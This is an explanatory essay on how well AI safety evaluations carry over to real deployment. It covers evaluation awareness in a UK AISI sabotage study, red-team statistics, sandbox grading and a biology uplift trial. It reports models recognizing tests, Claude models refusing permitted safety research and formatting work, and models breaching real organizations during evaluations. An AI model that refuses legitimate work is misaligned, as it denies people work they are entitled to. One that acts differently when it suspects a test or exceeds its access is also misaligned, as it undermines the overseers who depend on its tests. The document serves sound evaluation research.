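The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has tried to measure how closely a sandbox resembles real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four language models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. One model plays the user and makes up the software tools' replies, while the model under test does the work. To make this realistic, the researchers studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to the company's servers, and copied its tools and how it manages a conversation.

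To compare the sandbox with real use, they then took logs of their own work with Claude Code, summarized the tasks, and ran the same tasks through the sandbox. This separates two reasons why a test might be recognizable. If a model can distinguish a logged conversation from a sandboxed one about the same kind of work, something in the environment must reveal the sandbox. If it can recognize only the sabotage scenarios, the task itself probably reveals the test.

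The researchers showed models pairs of transcripts in random order and asked which was more likely to be a test. On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. On the sabotage scenarios, the models still identified the test with high accuracy. Their explanations often mentioned that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than ordinary programming.

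For ordinary programming tasks, then, the sandbox seems to be close to real use. The evidence is limited, because the models might have judged the transcripts more accurately if asked a different question. The logs also all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged test transcripts it had produced itself, so the logs and test transcripts differed in more than their setting.

The researchers argue that a model's recognizing a sabotage test may make the results less misleading than it seems. If the same high-stakes tasks come up in deployment, the model will be just as suspicious there, so the test will still be representative. This is right as long as the tasks come up in the same form. A company might instead give its assistant a sensitive job in many small, dull pieces, none of which looks like a test.

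None of the models sabotaged the research. A language model that graded the transcripts flagged a few cases, but people who read a sample of them judged them all to be false alarms. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example with research to make models less inclined to preserve themselves. Such refusals also happen outside the sandbox. Sonnet 4.5 had twice refused to help the institute's staff with their own work, once when asked only to format some text that described the test scenarios. Two anecdotes can't establish how common these refusals are.

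The study also shows why testers shouldn't infer ignorance from silence:

```
Scenarios in which the model mentioned
that it might be in a test                 Sonnet 4.5   Early Opus 4.5
Without a reasoning stage                  26.5%        12.7%
With a reasoning stage                     36.3%        17.1%
```

The early Opus 4.5 mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, yet when asked directly it was slightly better at distinguishing some tests from real use. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. The method can also hide suspicion, because when a model voices it, the program running the scenario may go back and try a different approach. The last version of a conversation therefore contains less suspicion than the whole set of attempts, so Souly and colleagues counted it in several ways.

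The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it has become more common for models to tell tests from deployment, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) seems to disagree. It judges that the evidence on systems up to mid-2025 tilts slightly against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, partly because positive results might reflect memorized facts. But a system can recognize a test without knowing much about itself, as long as it can pick up a difference between the text it sees in tests and the text it sees in deployment.

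Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead people to lose control of an AI system, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. None had high external validity, meaning good reason to expect its findings to hold in real deployment. They add that high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties. It would be irresponsible, for example, to test whether a system would copy itself across the internet by giving it a realistic chance to do so. In such cases, researchers can't make the comparison that the institute made for ordinary programming, and they can infer little about the danger from the lack of strong evidence.

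### What a clean result covers

Suppose a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate in such situations were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

That claim covers only situations like those in the trials. Suppose that 10% of deployment is of a kind that the trials left out, and that nothing is known about it. The system might always fail there, so the upper limit for deployment as a whole is

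0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

More trials of the same kind hardly help:

```
Trials without     Limit for tested     Limit for all
a failure          situations           deployment
300                1%                   10.9%
3,000              0.1%                 10.1%
30,000             0.01%                10.0%
```

Reweighting the results, as transportability methods do, can't fill this gap. The testers would do better to learn about the missing tenth. If they could show that the system fails there at most 5% of the time, the upper limit on its overall failure rate would fall from 10.9% to 1.4%.

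Evaluation awareness can make the untested share of deployment much larger than it looks. If a system reliably recognizes tests, no trial shows how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, even if the trials include every task it will meet. All of deployment is then untested in that respect, and the trials alone set no limit on the failure rate there.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur 2026) sets out three requirements for drawing conclusions from red-team evaluations, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. Statistical sufficiency requires enough trials to detect the difference in question. Distributional validity requires test inputs that represent those in deployment. Structural generalization requires the system's good behaviour to extend beyond the requests tested, so that passing reflects a lasting property of the system rather than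 a habit of refusing certain phrases.

The requirement for enough trials concerns how well the testers know what happens in the sandbox, which is step 1 of the inference from model to target. It doesn't concern the link between the two. Kaur's results on this step are more encouraging than critics of safety testing might expect. About 300 trials are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, and several public collections of test prompts are larger than that. But ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, far more than in any of the eight collections Kaur examined.

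These numbers apply to independent trials, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates. Suppose that 300 prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family. The usual correction divides 300 by 1.9, so the prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 2%.

Distributional validity requires test inputs to be close to deployment inputs. Finding no failures on one set of inputs doesn't limit how often a system could fail on another, unless something connects the two sets. Kaur compared the wording of two popular collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the collections were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. As Kaur notes, the real queries came from ordinary use, so the collections might still resemble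 what attackers write.

Similar wording is also a poor measure of closeness, because two requests that differ by one word might get very different responses if that word suggests a test.

Structural generalization mainly requires the test and deployment to share a causal factor. If a system refuses to help with a poisoning because it treats poisoning as harmful, the cause of its good behaviour will probably operate in deployment too, but if it has only learned to refuse one wording, that cause may be missing when someone phrases the request differently. Kaur suggests rewording the requests and trying new kinds of attack. This is a form of robustness analysis, but all the variations could share some feature that marks them as tests.

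Kaur also asks testers to try their methods on a system that they know has the fault, and model organisms can serve this purpose. Suppose that a procedure catches the faulty system 90% of the time and wrongly flags an acceptable one 10% of the time. A clean result then has a probability of 0.1 if the system is faulty and 0.9 if it is acceptable, so it divides the odds of a fault by nine. But if the system under test recognizes the procedure and the model organism didn't, the 90% is too high. If the procedure would really catch such a system only 20% of the time, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, which reduces them by just a ninth.

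### The weakest-link rule

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a different way to keep claims within the evidence. They list fifteen dimensions of a sandbox, including how well it represents the surroundings, how accurately it reproduces timing, how much it records, and whether it contains harm. A reviewer starts with a claim about deployment and picks out every dimension whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument. She grades the evidence on each as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and treats anything unclear as absent. The claim can't get a higher grade than its weakest necessary dimension:

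L(D) = min e(d), for every dimension d that claim D needs

Here e(d) is the grade for dimension d, and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can have.

One of their examples is an office assistant that completes nearly all its tasks on copies of websites, with simulated tools. Someone claims that it would be safe with real accounts. The sandbox may record everything and let others repeat the test exactly, so it is strong on those dimensions. But the test provides no evidence on containment, meaning whether permission controls would restrain the assistant in a real account, so it doesn't support the claim. The reviewer can still accept the narrower claim that the assistant completes these tasks with the tools it had in the sandbox. To support the original claim, the testers need evidence about permissions, which a thousand more tasks wouldn't provide.

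Unlike Weisberg's score, the rule doesn't let small matches make up for a serious mismatch. It also fits the two conditions well, because if the sandbox leaves out a cause that the claim depends on, or represents it badly, the grade for that dimension limits the whole claim. In another of their examples, a robot succeeds in simulation, but nobody has checked the simulated contact forces against real ones, so the claim that the robot is safe to work beside people gets weak support at best.

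However, the rule doesn't specify which dimensions a claim needs. Singh and colleagues want the reviewer to determine this from a hazard analysis and technical standards, and they forbid her to drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. She still needs to know what causes the outcome in deployment, so she faces the extrapolator's circle again. None of the fifteen dimensions specifically concerns whether the system can recognize the sandbox. A reviewer could consider this under evidence of transfer to the real world, but she would have to think of it herself.

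The rule also doesn't account for how small doubts add up. If a claim depends on five independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 59%. A reviewer who looked only at the weakest condition would see 90%. Singh and colleagues accept that strong grades throughout don't prove a claim is true, since the rule only sets an upper limit.

Testers also have to check that a sandbox is isolated because a test can do harm while it is running. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

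### Written tests and laboratory work

Researchers can sometimes compare a simplified test with one much closer to the real situation. Leading language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocol development and experimental troubleshooting. Governments and AI companies worry that the models could therefore help novices acquire dangerous skills. But these tests consist of short, well-defined problems on a screen, and the worry is about what people can do in a laboratory.

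Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomized trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Chance determined whether they could use only the internet or also the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They had a fully equipped laboratory, up to 39 four-hour sessions and as many attempts as they liked, but nobody taught them the techniques. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks:

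```
                                With models       Internet only
Completed all three             4 of 77 (5.2%)    5 of 76 (6.6%)
Succeeded at growing cells      68.8%             55.3%
```

Neither difference was statistically significant. But among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, those with models did significantly better at growing cells (79.7% versus 62.5%). The group with models also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results after the trial and estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

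Anyone who inferred from the written tests that novices with a model would work like experts would have been badly wrong. But the trial doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it couldn't rule out a substantial benefit. A 2.6-fold effect would matter a great deal among people who wanted to do harm.

The trial also gives some idea of why the written tests were a poor guide. In a written test, someone who understands the subject has already framed the question, but a novice in the laboratory has to think of the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for a task that required analysing genetic sequences, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models asked for materials sooner than people without them but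 were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Knowledge of biology was a shared factor in the written tests and the laboratory work, but the laboratory work also required support factors that the tests left out.

The trial is itself a stand-in for the situation that worries governments. Most of the participants were undergraduates, half studied biology or a related subject, and they were spending their summer on a study rather than planning an attack. People with a strong motive might persist for longer than eight weeks, though they might also have a worse laboratory. The AI models have also changed since mid-2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones. A new trial would be the best way to find out, but researchers could begin by testing newer models at the stage where the old ones failed. If the newer models reliably give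 the right sequences and materials, researchers can no longer rely on the 2025 result for that task. Even then, only a trial would show whether novices could carry out the rest of the work.
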